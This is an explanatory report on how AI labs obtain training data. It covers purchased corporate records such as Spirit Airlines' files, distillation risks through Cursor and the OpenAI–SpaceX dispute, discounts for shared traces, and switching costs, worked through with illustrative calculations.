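Labs can also buy records of work. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) explains that labs want them because together they show how people solved a problem. A support ticket might record that an employee can't log in, a chat the engineers' theories about the cause, an email the solution, and GitHub the change to the code. Protege, which helps others sell such records, had handled at least $100 million of data deals in 2026 by August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. But these records don't show where an AI agent goes wrong, so they can only partly replace traces.

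Sellers often keep the right to sell the same material again. In June 2026, Google invited some Android developers to sell it their apps' code, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). The offer was non-exclusive, so developers who accepted could also sell the code to Google's competitors. A lab can also spend a billion dollars or so on practice environments, so common lessons seem unlikely to stay with one company for long.

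Past competition between labs also suggests that rivals would catch up. Patel noted in December that people had expected chat traffic and synthetic data to give one lab a lasting lead, yet the top labs kept overtaking each other every month or so. He suspected that rumours, reverse engineering and staff moving between labs had spread each advance. If one lab made learning from deployment work, he expected the others to copy the method soon. The traces would be harder to copy, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a reason to expect a lead to last months rather than years.

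### Learning from a rival's model

A company that makes a coding tool can learn from other labs' models as well as its own. Suppose the shop's programmer had repaired the sales report in Cursor with a rival lab's model. Cursor sends the request and the file to that lab, receives twelve lines of code and shows them in the editor. The programmer keeps ten, rewrites two and merges the result. Cursor can then store the request, the original file, the rival model's attempt and the code the programmer merged.

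The rival lab has only the data that passed through its servers, and its own terms usually stop it from training even on that. So the lab may learn less from the job than the company that made the editor, even though the lab's model did the work.

If Cursor trained a model on the accepted code, it would be distilling from the rival on ten of the twelve lines. Users improve this data by rejecting wrong edits more often than right ones, so a model trained only on accepted edits could do better at such edits than the model that wrote them.

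OpenAI and Anthropic ban using their models' output to develop competing models. The ban clearly covers the ten lines, but it is less clear whether it covers the programmer's own two lines, the request, or the fact that the programmer kept most of the edit. A careful company could avoid training on the rival's text by turning the job into a practice task for its own model. It could also look at which jobs users prefer to give to a rival's model and build practice tasks for those.

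The ban is a contract term, so it doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. If the programmer publishes the repaired code, another lab may collect it from the public web without knowing that a competitor's model wrote most of it.

### OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX

A lab can't easily see what a customer does with its model's output, so it has to rely partly on trust. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. To explain its distrust, OpenAI said Elon Musk had admitted under oath earlier in the year that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, and cited a Forbes report on xAI's use of distilled OpenAI data to train models. It also said its contract allowed it to cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

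The cutoff might not have kept OpenAI's output out of Cursor. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models there by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access keys. Cursor would still have displayed the code and observed what users did with it.

OpenAI extended the November deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) says the deal keeps OpenAI's models in the product, now called Grok Build, and gives more developers and businesses access to its Astra models. According to Constantin, OpenAI said the agreement strengthened the protections on how its models and their outputs can be used, and credited "technical progress" by both companies. The announcement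 didn't describe these protections. SpaceX might, for example, label code from OpenAI's models to keep it out of training, but this is a guess.

OpenAI evidently decided that selling through a competitor's editor was worth the remaining risk of distillation. Outsiders can't judge how large that risk is, because they can't tell whether the training data for Grok 4.5 included code written by rivals' models. But the dispute shows that a lab has some power over an intermediary, because an editor without the most popular models would lose users and the traces they produce.

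### What SpaceX and Google paid for

SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion, but the price covered much more than data, so it doesn't prove that coding traces are extremely valuable. According to *SpaceX x Cursor* (Granda, 2026), an analyst's note for the research firm PitchBook, Cursor had more than a million daily users in April 2026 and revenue running at $2 billion a year. SpaceX also got Cursor's engineers, its coding model and a way to sell Grok to businesses.

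Investors were reportedly preparing to value Cursor at $50 billion without SpaceX. Granda treats the remaining $10 billion of SpaceX's price as a premium for making sure that the companies' joint model training succeeded. SpaceX's April announcement also included the option of paying Cursor $10 billion for their work together instead of buying the company. Neither $10 billion figure measures the value of the traces alone. The investors' $50 billion valuation already included whatever they expected Cursor's data to earn, and the payment for the joint work would also have covered what engineers did.

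The volume of text can't explain the premium. At $15 per million tokens, the price that Mechanize used in its estimate, two trillion tokens of model output would cost

2,000,000 × $15 = $30 million

which is about 0.3% of $10 billion. If SpaceX paid a large part of the premium for data, it must have been for users' choices and corrections, or for the right to keep collecting them.

Buying a source of traces can also damage it. In April, four months before OpenAI's notice, Granda said people liked Cursor because they could use whichever model worked best, and warned that ownership by SpaceX might end this.

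Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' business data is better evidence of the price of records alone, because the airline had stopped flying and Google bought no customers or staff with the data. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Google won the bankruptcy auction with a bid of $10 million and that Mercor was next at $7.5 million. Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* reports that a judge approved the sale on 17 November, after Google accepted more privacy safeguards.

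The price per message depends on which court filing one uses. In August the parties listed about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams chats, which comes to 1.7 cents a message. SmarterArticles cites a November filing that lists about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, which lowers the price to 0.4 cents. Google's full cost is higher because it must also pay for removing personal details, according to Constantin (2026), in *Spirit Airlines data*. The contractor must keep related records linked. This costs more than deleting names, but it lets someone follow one piece of work through several systems.

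Smaller companies have also received offers for their data. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) summarises an investigation of brokers who approach businesses that are still operating. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) describes sales by start-ups that are closing down.

| What the buyer wanted | Price | Outcome |
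|---|---|---|
| Cursor, the whole company | $60 billion | SpaceX bought it in August 2026 |
| Spirit Airlines' business data | $10 million, plus the cost of removing personal details | Court approved the sale to Google in November 2026 |
| A working company's internal files | $350,000 to $1.8 million | Brokers' offers |
| Internal records of Warmly, a start-up | Up to $300,000 | Warmly refused Mercor's offer |
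| A closed crypto start-up's code and workspace data | About $40,000 | Owner received $25,000 for the code and was still waiting for the rest |

Most of these records aren't traces, because they involve no AI model. Several of the sellers had no business left to protect, whereas a manufacturer that is still competing would want more money for records of its methods. The prices also reflect what buyers expect rather than what they have measured. According to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review report, no company has released tests that compare training on such data with the alternatives.

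### Paying customers to share

Labs and intermediaries already offer small rewards for traces. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced free usage for organisations that share their API traffic, and its *Good News! Extended* later announced an extension. As of September 2026, eligible organisations could get up to a million free tokens a day on larger models and ten million on smaller ones, or a quarter of that in the lowest usage tiers, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*.

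If the larger models cost $5 per million tokens and the smaller ones $0.50 (both invented prices), the full allowance would be worth $10 a day, or $3,650 a year. This might persuade a single developer, but not a bank. OpenAI doesn't let Enterprise customers share traffic this way anyway. The free tokens don't cover tool use, so the offer is less attractive to companies that run agents.

OpenAI offers up to seven free evaluation runs a week to customers who share their evaluations. The shared evaluations could be worth more to a lab than ordinary usage records because they contain the customer's own definition of good work, which usage records often lack.

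Anthropic used to pay for traces as well. Its Development Partner Program, which covers sessions in Claude Code, once gave customers a discount of $0.09 per million tokens read from the cache, according to a search result in Anthropic's help centre. Those tokens then cost $0.30 per million on Claude Sonnet 4, so the discount for that model would have been 30%. The discount ran until 31 July 2025. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* now mentions no discount, although the company still invites customers to join and keeps their sessions for up to two years. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many labs' models, takes 1% off the price for customers who let it use their prompts and the models' answers.

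Whether a discount pays depends on how many customers take it and how much the traces improve sales. Suppose a lab sells $10 billion of usage a year and keeps half of any additional sales as profit. It spends $50 million a year to clean the traces and train on them, and larger discounts persuade more customers to share. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Discount | Share of sales it applies to | Yearly cost, including $50 million for processing | Extra sales needed to break even |
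|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | $52 million | $104 million (1%) |
| 10% | 20% | $250 million | $500 million (5%) |
| 30% | 50% | $1.55 billion | $3.1 billion (31%) |

The lab gets 25 times as many traces in the bottom row as in the top row, but pays about 30 times as much. If the later traces improve the model less than the earlier ones, the large discount is a bad bargain. The lab also has to recover the money before its rivals catch up. If they match the improvement after six months, sales in the middle row would have to be 10% higher during those months.

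The lab could instead compare the discount with the price of a built task. Suppose a session costs a customer $2, so a 10% discount costs the lab $0.20. If one session in 100 contains a correction worth training on, the lab pays $20 for each correction. It breaks even with the cheapest built tasks, which cost about $200, when

$0.20 ÷ $200 = 1 in 1,000

sessions is useful. Permission therefore looks cheap as long as useful corrections aren't very rare. But a built task comes with a grader, and the lab would still have to write one for the correction.

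OpenAI's offer had lasted almost two years by September 2026, which suggests OpenAI considers it worthwhile. But free usage also attracts developers who may later become paying customers, so the company might keep the offer even if the traces were of little use.

### What customers can demand

With pooled learning, a company that refuses to share still gets the better model. Suppose 10,000 similar companies share their traces, and the improvement is worth $100,000 a year to each of them. If every company contributes equally, one that withdraws loses only about

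$100,000 ÷ 10,000 = $10

of benefit a year. Any company that worries about what Brown calls a knowledge leak would give up $10 to keep its methods away from competitors. The lab must therefore pay companies to share, or make refusal more expensive.

Patel expects labs to do the latter by withholding their best models from companies that refuse. No lab has publicly done this to get training data, but Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a similar test, since companies had to let Anthropic retain their data to use its best models. Many businesses declined. Anthropic announced an alternative two weeks after OpenAI previewed a competing system, described in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), though OpenAI's move may not have been the cause.

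The retention rule didn't involve training, and customers would probably have objected more strongly if it had. As long as several labs have models of similar quality, a lab that insists on traces will lose some customers to one that doesn't. Patel's threat would work much better for a lab whose model was far ahead, but the traces are supposed to create that lead, so the lab would need the lead before it could demand the traces.

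Large customers can also train open-weight models on their own traffic, as Shopify does. Individuals have much less power, because they rarely negotiate and many personal plans allow training by default. A lab can therefore get traces from individuals almost for free, but these contain less of the specialised work that rivals would find hard to imitate.

Customers can gain even if they never negotiate. When two labs offer equally good models, each has a reason to cut its price to win business from the other. Much of the value of better training then goes to customers, including those who contributed nothing.

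### Shared models and switching costs

Labs can avoid this competition mainly through switching costs. Patel asked Dario Amodei how AI labs would make money, and Amodei compared them with cloud providers, which sell similar services but earn high margins. Patel thinks cloud providers earn those margins because moving to another provider is slow and expensive, whereas AI customers can switch in the middle of a project. He expects switching to become harder when a model learns from one company's work, because replacing it would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience there.

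This is customer-specific learning. Hagiu and Wright call it within-user learning and distinguish it from across-user learning, their term for pooling. Its effect on prices depends on how quickly a replacement can catch up. Suppose a model trained on a company's work saves the company $300,000 a year more than a new model would, and a rival needs six months of steady improvement to match it. The average disadvantage during those months is half the full amount, so switching costs the company

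$300,000 × ½ year × ½ = $75,000

and the lab can charge up to about that much extra, once, before the company has a reason to leave. These numbers are also invented. If the company has kept its own traces and can use them to train the rival's model in two weeks, the loss falls to about $5,800, plus the cost of training. A customer that wants to avoid being locked in should therefore make sure it can export its sessions, including the corrections. The labs' ban on using output to develop competing models might get in the way, since the sessions contain the old model's work.

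A base-model loop can deliver only pooled learning, because the lab builds one base model for everyone. If the shop's correction teaches the model how to handle days without orders, competing shops get the same improvement. The original shop then has no particular reason to stay, and will leave when another lab offers a better or cheaper model. To profit from the loop, the lab has to keep its shared model ahead of its rivals' models.

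Customers would find it hard to switch labs only if they lost something specific to them, such as a memory, a small set of extra weights or a private copy of the model. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from China, has to generate more than 2,400 sequences at once to run efficiently, so only large companies could have enough use for a full private copy. Those companies are also best able to demand control of their data.

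A lab can offer customer-specific learning by training extra weights on top of its base model. These weights generally don't work with a different base, so when the lab replaces the base, it has to train them again from the customer's stored traces. It can't do this if it has deleted the traces, as business contracts often require. If the customer holds the traces, the change of base is a convenient time for the customer to have a rival train on them too and compare the results.
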